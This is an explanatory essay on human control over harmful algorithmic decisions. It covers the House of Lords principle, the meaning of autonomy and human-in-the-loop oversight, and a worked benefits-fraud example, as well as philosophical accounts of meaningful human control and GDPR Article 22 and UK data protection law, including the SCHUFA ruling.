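# Human control over algorithmic decisions that can harm people

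## What the principle says and the terms it needs

Human control over algorithmic decisions is the principle that no computer system should have the power to harm a person on its own, so that a human can always keep or regain control of its decisions. In April 2018, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, put this bluntly when it proposed that nobody should ever give artificial intelligence (AI) the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

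An algorithmic decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system produces or largely determines, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a stopped welfare payment. Some of these systems apply fixed rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from past cases. The difference matters little to the people affected, who can seldom tell which kind of system was used.

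### Where the sentence comes from

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) is the report of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Lords appointed in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee had thirteen members, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, and published the report on 16 April 2018. It proposed five principles as "a starting point" for a code that companies and public bodies could sign up to, and the sentence about hurting people is the fifth. A select committee can only recommend legislation, and this one did not ask for any. The code would have no statutory basis, "at least initially". An outside body would check whether signatories kept to it and might, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval.

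In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (June 2018), ministers neither adopted nor rejected the five principles. They mentioned "high level themes" and left the matter to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body they were still setting up. Legislation has been slow. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2025). The principle may therefore carry moral weight for some readers, but it has no legal force. Binding rules exist, mostly in data protection law, but they use different terms and tests.

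*Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018), published on the barrister-run UK Human Rights Blog two days after the committee's report, wrongly calls the principle the main recommendation. The call for a code is number 74 in the report's list of conclusions and recommendations, and the principle is one line of the code's suggested contents. The post also compares the committee's proposals with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. The Lords' sentence instead restricts the people who hand over power to AI, and it leaves them free to do harmful things themselves, so an official may still stop someone's benefit.

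Other groups were drafting similar principles at about the same time. Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* came out in December 2018. Its ninth principle covers any decision that affects "a person's life, quality of life, or reputation". A human being must make the final decision, freely and with the relevant information, "where time and circumstance permit". The exception for time and circumstance does not apply to the decision to kill, which a human must always make.

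The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a High-Level Expert Group presented in April 2019, are milder. According to the key passage, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, AI systems should "support human autonomy and decision-making" and "allow for human oversight". Human oversight means watching a system in use with the ability to correct, override or stop it.

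The same software can pass under one of these wordings and fail under another. Suppose a program stops payments immediately and lets an official restore them afterwards. It passes the European test because it allows for human oversight. It fails the Montréal test in every case that no official reviews, because there was time for a human to decide and none did. Whether it passes the Lords' test depends on the meaning of "autonomous", which the committee did not define where it used the word.

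### Hurt, autonomous, power

The press took "hurt" to mean bodily violence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, a later Lords debate, Holmes, who had served on the 2018 committee, recalled that the one line journalists wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity". The committee itself discussed harm in much more everyday settings. In its chapter on legal liability, it asks who should answer for a decision about a mortgage, the diagnosis of an illness or the behaviour of an automated vehicle. The fifth principle also lists deceiving, which is not a physical injury.

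"Hurt" can cover injury to the body, loss of liberty and loss of income. This wide reading is better, because a stopped payment that leaves a family unable to pay its rent hurts them in the ordinary sense of the word. But it needs a threshold, or it would include a spam filter that hides a party invitation. The usual threshold is a significant decision, meaning one that has a legal effect on a person or a similarly serious effect, such as the loss of credit, a job or liberty.

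"Autonomous" is a harder term because some people use it to mean that nobody approves each act, and others to mean that nobody can intervene at all. The committee found both meanings in its evidence on weapons, where governments have written definitions. The United States called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. France required a total absence of human supervision and of any link to the chain of command. A weapon that selects and engages its own targets while an officer watches and can stop it is autonomous under the American definition but not the French one.

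The UK's Ministry of Defence had defined autonomy even more strictly. Its 2017 guidance describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told the committee that such a strict threshold was effectively meaningless, and the members recommended that the government align its definition with those of other countries. If the committee's own principle used the ministry's definition, it would permit nearly everything it appears to forbid, because hardly any software that stops benefit payments understands anybody's intent.

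The French reading has a similar weakness outside the military, since almost every office computer has an off switch and a manager who could in theory use it. For decisions about people, it is more useful to say that a system acts autonomously when its decision takes effect without a person approving that decision. Whether someone can intervene later is a separate question and should have its own term.

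The principle also needs a definition of "power". If it means legal authority, software hardly ever has any, because the authority to stop a benefit, for example, belongs to a department or an official however the work gets done. An office could then comply by printing an official's name at the foot of each letter. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists as a common mistake the assumption that a decision is no longer automated once a human supervises it. Officials may accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, without checking it or despite their own evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias, and where it occurs the process is in effect automated, whoever signs. The EDPS advises offices that rely heavily on a system's recommendations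 to presume that the process is automated and to design the oversight as if the system acted alone.

Power here therefore means practical effect, meaning what happens to the person if everybody in the office behaves as they usually do. By the same reasoning, the principle should not be limited to "artificial intelligence", the term used in the Lords' sentence. The EDPS counts both systems that run on predefined rules and systems that learn as automated decision-making, and a claimant whose money stops is no better off if the cause is one crude rule rather than a neural network.

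### What an airbag does to the literal reading

Taken together, these readings mean the principle forbids any algorithm whose unapproved output can seriously hurt somebody. That includes the algorithm in an airbag. When a sensor registers a sudden deceleration, a controller compares the signal with stored thresholds and inflates the bag within a few hundredths of a second. The bag can injure the person it hits, and it inflates too quickly for anyone to approve it first.

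An automatic emergency brake does much the same with more computing. It uses cameras or radar to estimate that a collision is coming and applies the brakes. If the estimate is wrong, the car behind may hit the braking car. Taken literally, the principle would remove both devices from cars, and more people would get hurt. The committee almost certainly did not want that.

Limiting the principle to AI would be a poor way to exempt airbags. It would also exempt a benefits office whose software applied a single fixed rule, and it would still forbid an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians by machine learning.

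A better answer starts from the lack of time, as the Montréal exception does. A crash happens too quickly for a person to decide, and waiting for approval would cause the injury the device is meant to prevent. People still made a decision earlier, when engineers chose and tested the thresholds before the car went on sale. The airbag is also easier to justify because it protects the same person it might injure. This is less true of the brake, because the driver behind shares the risk and had no say in it.

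That suggests a narrower principle. Where there is time for a human to act before a serious harm takes effect, a human must make the decision or be able to veto it. Where there is no time, people must have fixed in advance what the system may do and when, they must be able to switch it off, and they must answer for the results. The exception for urgent decisions needs watching because organisations can create the urgency themselves. The physics of a crash determines how fast an airbag must deploy, but a benefits office sets its own deadlines and could usually wait a few days.

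### Staying in control and regaining it

The narrower principle contains two requirements that people often call "human control" without distinguishing them. Staying in control means that a human makes the decision, or can veto it, before it affects the person. Regaining control means that a human can stop the system or reverse its decision afterwards.

Regaining control is worth more when the harm can be reversed. An office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it cannot always undo the eviction that followed, and nobody can reverse a death. The EDPS therefore holds that oversight of a running system matters most while an operator can still intervene "before its output takes effect".

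Two phrases from engineering and military usage describe how an organisation arranges human control. A human is "in the loop" if no decision takes effect until a person acts, and "on the loop" if decisions take effect unless a person intervenes. This report calls the person in either position the reviewer, and calls a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output an override. Others use the phrases more loosely. The House of Lords committee noted that "human in the loop" had come to mean many things, and one of Sharkey's examples, a missile defence system with a brief veto period, is on the loop by these definitions.

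In practice, the two arrangements differ when the reviewer does nothing, perhaps because she is ill or has four hundred other cases. With a human in the loop, the case waits in a queue and the person affected keeps the benefit, job or account, whereas with a human on the loop, the harm goes ahead. An on-the-loop arrangement therefore keeps a human in control only during the veto period, and only if somebody is watching. After that, a human can only try to regain control.

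Designers sometimes propose a compromise in which the system handles routine cases and passes unusual ones to a person. The EDPS gives a welfare example: software that finds a conflict between income records and declared income should alert an operator and, if necessary, hand the case over. But the EDPS warns against relying on this. Such systems are often bad at detecting cases they can't handle well, so they may treat the cases that most need a person as routine. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if nobody built a way for it to hand the case over.

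### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

The example below makes these arrangements easier to compare. The office and its figures are invented, and the figures are small enough to check by hand.

The office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. An algorithm looks for signs of fraud and flags 500 claims, which suspends their payment. Of the flagged claims, 150 are fraudulent and the other 350 are legitimate.

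| Claims in one month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Honest | 350 | 9,450 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The algorithm sorts 9,600 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so a salesman could truthfully call it 96 per cent accurate. It catches three in four frauds, but seven in ten of the claims it flags are honest. This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The algorithm wrongly flags under 4 per cent of the honest claims, but that amounts to 350 claims, compared with the 150 frauds it catches.

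With no human involved, 350 honest claimants lose their income every month. That is 4,200 wrongful suspensions a year, and some may affect the same household twice.

With a reviewer in the loop, payments continue until she has decided each of the 500 flagged cases. No honest claimant loses money in the meantime, but the 150 fraudulent claimants also keep being paid until she reaches them. With the reviewer on the loop, each suspension takes effect on payment day unless she has cancelled it, so only the honest claimants whose files she reaches in time keep their money. If the office reviews cases only after suspending them, all 350 honest claimants miss a payment before a good reviewer can repay them.

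These outcomes assume that the reviewer reads the files. If she approves all 500 flags without opening the files, the in-the-loop office takes income from the same 350 people as the office with no human in it, only a little later.

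## Deciding what the human control is for

People have to decide why an algorithmic decision process includes a human before they can judge the process or design a better one. Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office approves all 500 of an algorithm's flags without opening a file. She is useless if the office hired her to catch mistakes, but she is doing her job if it only wanted a person's name on the letter.

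Most writing on this subject uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for an ethical standard under which a system's harmful acts must answer to human reasons and to an identifiable human who is responsible for them. The phrase comes from arguments about weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, the British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that there is a more basic problem, which is that writers usually ask who should exercise control and when, but not what the control is for.

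### Five purposes

Davidovic distinguishes five purposes. The most familiar is safety. A person in the process may prevent mistakes, and where that person should sit is an empirical question. The best place might be at the final decision, in a supervising role, or only at the point where somebody chooses to deploy the system. Another purpose is responsibility, so that people know whom to hold to account. For this, Davidovic would accept even an arbitrary choice of person, as long as the choice is clear. She includes under morality and dignity the view that a machine should not impose grave harm by itself, which on most accounts means that a human must be the last link before the harm.

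When the purpose is democratic engagement and consent, the humans in control are the people affected, and officials only have to make that possible. A prisoner whose parole depends partly on a risk score should understand the score well enough to challenge it, even if the tool is accurate and treats racial groups alike. The last purpose is institutional stability, which is the trust people place in an institution because humans appear to be in charge of it. Davidovic's example is a self-driving car that keeps a human as a back-up because pedestrians then trust the car more, even though the human makes no statistical difference to safety.

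She leaves open whether that last reason is a good one, but for a benefits office it is a bad one. A claimant who believes that an official has checked her file has less reason to appeal, so pretending to check it can do harm that an openly automated decision would not. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of talk to greenwashing, because people write "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible and never explain what the human does.

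The purpose also determines how much the human needs to know about the system. If the purpose is safety, Davidovic thinks it may be enough to know the common ways the system fails, and so when not to trust it. Someone who will have to answer for the results needs to know enough to be justified in believing that using the system is right. Otherwise she may be able to plead ignorance.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who write about weapons, have a shorter list of purposes, which Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The human must prevent malfunctions (a "fail-safe actor"), provide someone to hold to account (an "accountability attractor"), and keep decisions about persons in the hands of persons (a "moral agency enactor"). These match the first three of Davidovic's purposes but leave out consent, since the targets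 of an attack are not asked to agree to it. A benefits office that used this list would therefore omit consent, which matters a great deal to its claimants.

Calvert also lists three policies for applying these roles. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" a human monitors the system and steps in when necessary. These two correspond roughly to being in the loop and on the loop. Under "boxed autonomy" a human confines the system to limits fixed in advance. For example, an office could let its software withhold at most a tenth of any payment. That might make the system much safer, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should decide each case.

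### Safety

The safety argument rests on things that people still do better than machines. Davidovic imagines a drone whose software classifies a man as a combatant because it mistakes his carpet for a rocket launcher. A human who looked at the picture could call off the attack. In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, a 2024 chapter on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Linda Eggert describes a real case from September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, went against protocol and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. But a single case can't show how often the human would have been the one to get it wrong.

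Whether a veto helps depends on the algorithm as well as the reviewer. Suppose the office's reviewer reads every flagged file and judges four in five correctly, whether or not the claimant is honest. Then suppose the office buys a better algorithm, which flags the same 150 fraudulent claims but only 10 honest ones instead of 350, while the reviewer's skill stays the same.

| Arrangement | Honest claimants suspended | Flagged frauds still paid | Mistakes among flagged claims |
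|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, no reviewer | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Old algorithm, with reviewer | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| New algorithm, no reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| New algorithm, with reviewer | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The reviewer removes most of the old algorithm's mistakes but more than triples the new one's. The new algorithm wrongly flags few honest claimants for her to clear, but it flags just as many frauds, whom she can clear by mistake.

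The office may still have reason to keep her. The last column gives missed frauds and wrongful suspensions equal weight, and few people would agree with that. She saves eight honest claimants a month from losing their income, but also lets 30 frauds through. An office that thinks one wrongful suspension is worse than four missed frauds should keep her. The case for a veto is weaker where both kinds of mistake injure people. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis harms the patient, and a naval officer who hesitates over an incoming missile may lose the ship.

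There is some evidence that such combinations disappoint in practice. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of over a hundred peer-reviewed studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination also lost performance where the AI outperformed the humans, and gained where it didn't. Because the comparison is with the better of the two, the survey doesn't show that unaided clerks would do worse if they were given software.

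Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* that, special circumstances aside, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" in the relevant domain or subdomain. Their reason is that people become complacent when they supervise a reliable machine. A reviewer who sees the software make mistakes every day will probably keep checking it. The new algorithm's flags would be right about 94 times in 100, so she may well stop looking, and then nobody protects the other six claimants. The dangerous tools are the ones people trust even though they still need supervision. Once a tool is far better than the reviewer, her inattention does much less harm.

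Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the condition is met. An official who never suspected anybody would get 98 per cent of claims right, beating the old algorithm's 96. It is more useful to ask which job the tool is better at, as the word "subdomain" suggests. The old algorithm may well beat an official at choosing which files to open, since fraud is far more common among the claims it flags than among claims in general. But when used to decide whose payments to stop, it is wrong seven times in ten, and a competent official who had read the files would surely do better. Zerilli and colleagues find dividing the work in this way the most promising strategy, with highly proficient software and people each doing what they do best.

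If safety is the only purpose, then, the right arrangement may involve no human at the moment of decision. Davidovic accepts this for ship defences against missiles, where the machine is used for its speed. People instead test the system before and during use. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a legal chapter on military AI, similarly puts more emphasis on the stages before deployment, which it calls "compliance by design".

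### Responsibility

However well the office tests its software, some mistakes will remain, and somebody has to answer for them. But when a machine causes a harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen, it would be unfair to blame any human for it. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) for it, and Sparrow's paper is about killer robots. Eggert describes the worry that the operators, programmers and manufacturers may all be too far removed from the harm, morally or causally, to answer for it.

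One reply is that distance does not excuse people from responsibility. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the example of someone who throws a stone at a window and runs off before it lands. The thrower is still responsible for the broken glass. In the card's other example, a police dog handler has done nothing wrong if a well-trained dog acts out of character because of something unexpected, but may be entirely responsible if the training was poor or the event was predictable. According to the card, a device between the person and the outcome creates no accountability gap.

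The dog example doesn't fully support that conclusion. If nobody could have foreseen the bite, nobody is to blame for it, and harm that nobody could foresee is what worries people about learning machines. But such surprises should be uncommon in a benefits office. Its managers can't know which honest claimants the algorithm will flag next month, but they know from their own figures that there will be about 350. People who start a process knowing its rate of injury have foreseen the injuries, even if they can't name the victims.

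Military writers say much the same about commanders. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) treats the responsibilities of command as inalienable. It also warns that AI can serve as a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedures let leaders feel that violence was technically authorised and not their own. On this view, leaders remain responsible but may stop feeling responsible and take less care.

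Eggert adds that people want someone to be responsible for at least two reasons, punishment and compensation. Of these, only punishment requires a culpable person. States pay reparations for unjust wars even when the wrongdoers are dead. A benefits office can likewise repay a claimant without first finding out whose fault the mistake was. So a responsibility gap, where one exists, is mainly an obstacle to punishment.

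Davidovic's point about assigning responsibility arbitrarily holds for compensation, where the claimant mostly needs to know who pays, but arbitrary blame looks unfair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts may also find it hard to enforce responsibility against people who lacked the relevant control, and an organisation could use the arrangement to keep a junior employee as a scapegoat.

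Eggert proposes that human control turns a harm done by a machine into a human's failure to prevent it. If the reviewer could and should have cancelled a wrongful suspension, the harm is her omission. But she must have had a real chance to cancel it. If her manager gave her 500 files to review in one afternoon, the failure is mostly the manager's.

### Dignity

Some people would object to the software even if it made fewer mistakes than any official and the office's director accepted the blame for those it did make. In a 2016 memorandum to delegates at weapons talks, which Eggert quotes, Human Rights Watch argued that machines cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss, and that letting them decide to kill therefore violates human dignity. Davidovic thinks similar reasons could apply to end-of-life decisions, the distribution of medical resources, and social services.

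People often respect dignity no better than machines do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of anger or panic, which robots do not feel, and an official who stops forty payments in a morning without reading a file doesn't respect the claimants' dignity either. Eggert accepts that human cruelty shows human control doesn't guarantee dignity, but argues that it doesn't show a machine's decision is harmless. There may be two kinds of violation. She also points out that only humans have the capacity to appreciate the value of life, whether or not they use it. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see how a claimant benefits from this capacity if the official deciding her case doesn't use it.

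Alex Leveringhaus, whom Eggert discusses, replies that human programmers make the large choice, such as to attack enemy combatants, and the machine only chooses which ones. Human soldiers also attack combatants because they are combatants, so he sees no special insult in the machine's choice. This reply is weaker for decisions about benefits. Stopping payments to people who commit fraud is a choice about a category, but putting a particular woman in that category accuses her of fraud. If the algorithm flags her because her file resembles files from past fraud cases, no human has judged that she did anything wrong.

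Eggert suggests that people may want human control because they value a decision-maker who can feel guilt or regret about the harm. If so, the official has to consider the case and, where there is time, hear the claimant, not just sign the decision. This leads to more mistakes when the software is more accurate than the official. With the new algorithm, the reviewer lets 30 frauds a month through, which an office might reasonably accept. In war, the mistakes might mean more innocent deaths, and Eggert leaves that conflict unresolved.

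### What Eggert thinks control cannot do

Eggert argues that meaningful human control does "considerably less" than people assume to solve three problems, which she calls compliance, dignity and responsibility, but she does not want to abandon it. Wilson and colleagues find the same three problems in health care, finance, vehicles and aviation.

The compliance problem is that autonomous weapons may be unable to obey the laws of war, for example because they can't tell civilians from combatants. A human supervisor might prevent some violations. But the laws of war permit some killing that Eggert considers morally wrong, such as the "collateral" killing of civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim, and a supervisor who enforces the law won't prevent such killing. Similarly, if the regulation in the benefits office is unfair, a reviewer who makes sure that each suspension follows it will still leave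 claimants treated unfairly.

Eggert also sees a conflict between autonomy and control, by which she means direct, real-time control over decisions about life and death. A weapon under that kind of control no longer selects and attacks targets by itself, so demanding control may amount to demanding a ban. Such control would also take away some of the speed that made the weapon attractive. Merel Ekelhof, another writer on weapons, points out that people exercise control much earlier, when they set objectives and limits. Eggert answers that programming a weapon in advance does not put it under human control when it later picks a target.

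This conflict is serious for a missile defence system but slight for a benefits office, because the office can usually wait a few days and most of the software's value lies in finding suspicious claims.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue that people don't have to be close to the harm in time or space to have control. They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human action, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to strong reasons for or against acting, and is their own. An agoraphobic man who can't go out to help someone in the street fails the first test, because his phobia prevents him from acting on a reason he recognises. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as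 part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests to it.

Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. The system should report children if, and only if, they were there. The commander's reasons should then affect what the system does.

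A system can give good results without tracking anything relevant. In one experiment, software learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies with good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud algorithm could similarly flag honest claimants who had moved house if past fraudsters had often done so. The condition does not require perfection, and somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for each use.

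The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Because the same person must meet both requirements, tracing fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

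An office can meet either condition without the other. Suppose it buys software that compares declared income with payroll records and lifts the flag as soon as a claimant corrects an error. The software responds to undeclared income, which is the law's reason for stopping a payment, reliably enough to meet the tracking condition. The supplier's engineers know that a few small employers send their records six weeks late, but they assume the office checks for this. The office manager accepts responsibility for every suspension but believes the records are always current. The office doesn't meet the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the software's limits and feels responsible for its effects.

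Suppose an office flags everyone who has changed address twice in a year. The manager wrote the rule and knows that it flags people who have fled a violent partner. She also signs the letters and takes the angry phone calls, so the rule satisfies the tracing condition. But it fails the tracking condition, because moving house is not a reason to stop anyone's benefit, and an honest claimant who moves twice gets the same flag as a fraudulent one.

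The two offices need different fixes. The first could train its manager and require the supplier to explain the software's limits to her. The second needs a better rule, or it could send recent movers' claims to an official instead of through the automated process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest changing the surroundings of self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists, for example by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes.

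On their account, if the second manager wanted to frighten people out of claiming, her rule would track her reasons quite well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of awkward result. They argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. Control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Whoever applies the tracking condition must therefore say whose reasons count. For benefits, the law on entitlement is a better source of reasons than the wishes of whoever runs the office.

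### From purpose to arrangement

Tracking and tracing cover much of what safety and responsibility require. But an office could meet both conditions without any official looking at a claimant's file or listening to her, so they do not settle the questions of dignity and consent. Davidovic notes that one call for human control may have several purposes, and an office then has to meet the requirements of each.

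| Purpose | What it requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, where people catch errors the software misses | A veto before the harm, and evidence that the veto reduces harm | The reviewer reads each flagged file, and the office compares results with and without her |
| Safety, where the software is significantly better than people | Only good testing, before and during use | The office regularly counts wrongful suspensions and missed frauds separately |
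| Responsibility, for blame | A named responsible person who understands the system and can prevent the harm | A manager knows the software's limits and can switch it off |
| Responsibility, for compensation | An organisation that must pay, whoever was at fault | The office repays the lost income and the costs that followed |
| Dignity | A person who considers the case and decides before the harm | An official hears the claimant before stopping her payment |
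| Democratic engagement and consent | A hearing, with reasons the affected person can understand and contest | The claimant learns why the software flagged her and can dispute it |
| Institutional stability | Public trust, which an office should earn by meeting the other requirements | The office tells claimants truthfully what its reviewer does |

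## Deciding whether an algorithm may decide alone

Before an office lets an algorithm decide alone, it has to check whether the law allows it. In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy of that article when it left the EU and later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Police forces work under separate rules.

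In both laws, these articles apply only when there is a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated, meaning that no human takes a meaningful part in it. Otherwise, the rest of data protection law still applies. When all three conditions are met, the organisation has to ask whether it may decide this way at all and what safeguards it owes the person. The EU and the UK differ mainly at this last step.

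### A significant decision about a person

The rules protect individuals, so they don't cover a program that rejects a company's bid for a contract. They also apply only to decisions, which are not always easy to spot. The benefits office's algorithm makes a decision about a claimant when it stops her payment, but probably not when it only moves her file up the pile that an official works through, because nothing happens to her until the official acts.

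In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities count denying someone a benefit granted by law, such as housing benefit, as a legal effect, which makes the decision significant. Refusing a loan usually has no legal effect, because nobody has a right to a loan, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly serious effect. Advertising is not normally significant. The authorities make an exception when advertisers repeatedly target people in financial trouble with high-interest loans, so an advert's significance can depend on who sees it.

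Neither law requires the effect to be bad. In the UK this looks deliberate, because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which created the new articles, also contains a version for the police that covers only "adverse" effects. Software that grants benefits automatically therefore makes significant decisions too. An office could sensibly let software approve claims and send every refusal to a person, but the approvals would still have to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

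### Whether the software decided alone

Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The GDPR does not define the term, but the European guidelines set much the same standard. A token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the human needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The words "in the taking of" are important because an official who first reads a file a week after the payment stopped had no part in the decision to stop it. Her review may correct the outcome, but it doesn't change how the office took the decision.

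An office also has to determine whether each individual decision is solely automated, because the answer can differ within one system. Suppose a reviewer on the loop checks 200 of the 500 flagged files before payment day. The other 300 suspensions are solely automated, even though they come from the same office and the claimants get the same letter.

Courts have examined organisations' claims that their staff were involved in a decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that four Uber drivers went to court after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. Uber said its employees had checked the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

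### When a score is already a decision

The software and the human may also belong to different organisations. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in SCHUFA (case C-634/21), which it decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a debt.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered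 the score.

The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Counting SCHUFA's credit score as a decision prevents two companies from splitting an automated decision so that neither has to account for it. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

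The same could happen at a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a supplier. The judgment concerns credit scores and contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to benefit claims. It probably should, because a claimant who cannot get an explanation from either the supplier or the office is in the same position as the loan applicant.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. It set no percentage, and "almost all cases" describes the facts of this case without setting a minimum. The agency itself may not know whether its score counts as a decision, because one bank may refuse everyone below a certain score while another treats the score as one factor among ten. The same score would then be a decision at the first bank but only information at the second.

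How often officials agree with the score does not show how much they rely on it, because agreement also rises when the algorithm becomes more accurate. The benefits office's reviewer, who is right about four files in five, would uphold 190 of the old algorithm's 500 flags, or 38 per cent. She would uphold 122 of the more accurate algorithm's 160 flags, or 76 per cent, even though she relies on the software no more than before. A better check would be to show officials the same file with a high score and with a low one. If their decision usually changes with the score, they rely on it heavily.

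### The European prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated significant decision. In the SCHUFA case the Court read this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, though the wording could suggest that each person has to object. An organisation therefore needs one of three exceptions before it lets software make such a decision alone.

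The contract exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. According to the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank that receives ten loan applications a week could have staff read them. A bank that promises an answer within a minute has a stronger case for automation, although it chose that deadline itself. The benefits office can't use this exception, because its claimants' rights come from legislation.

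Under the second exception, EU or national law can authorise the decision if it also sets out suitable safeguards. The preamble says such a law might cover monitoring fraud and tax evasion, so this is the natural route for a benefits office. The authorisation might resemble section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. An EU country would have to add safeguards to a provision like that.

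The last exception is explicit consent, which a person must be free to refuse. A claimant who needs benefits to pay the rent is hardly free to refuse. A lender can rely on consent more easily, but only if a person reads the applications of those who refuse, so that they don't lose the chance of a loan.

An organisation that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law determines which suitable safeguards apply.

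Even an organisation with a valid exception may not base a significant, solely automated decision on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Sensitive data includes data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify someone.

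### The British permission

The UK has reversed the default, so an organisation there may take most significant decisions by software alone without needing one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful ground for using the data, as it would for any other processing. Under Article 22C it must also give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

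Article 22B keeps a restriction on decisions based even partly on sensitive data. Explicit consent satisfies it only if the person consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. A lender would not qualify if it used health records with the applicant's consent but also used an address history bought elsewhere without it. Without such consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and there must also be a substantial public interest.

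An organisation also may not leave a significant decision to software if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for using data for purposes listed in the legislation, such as preventing crime. A private company that screens customers for fraud on this ground would therefore need to involve a human in significant decisions. The benefits office would normally rely on its public duties instead, so the restriction would not affect it.

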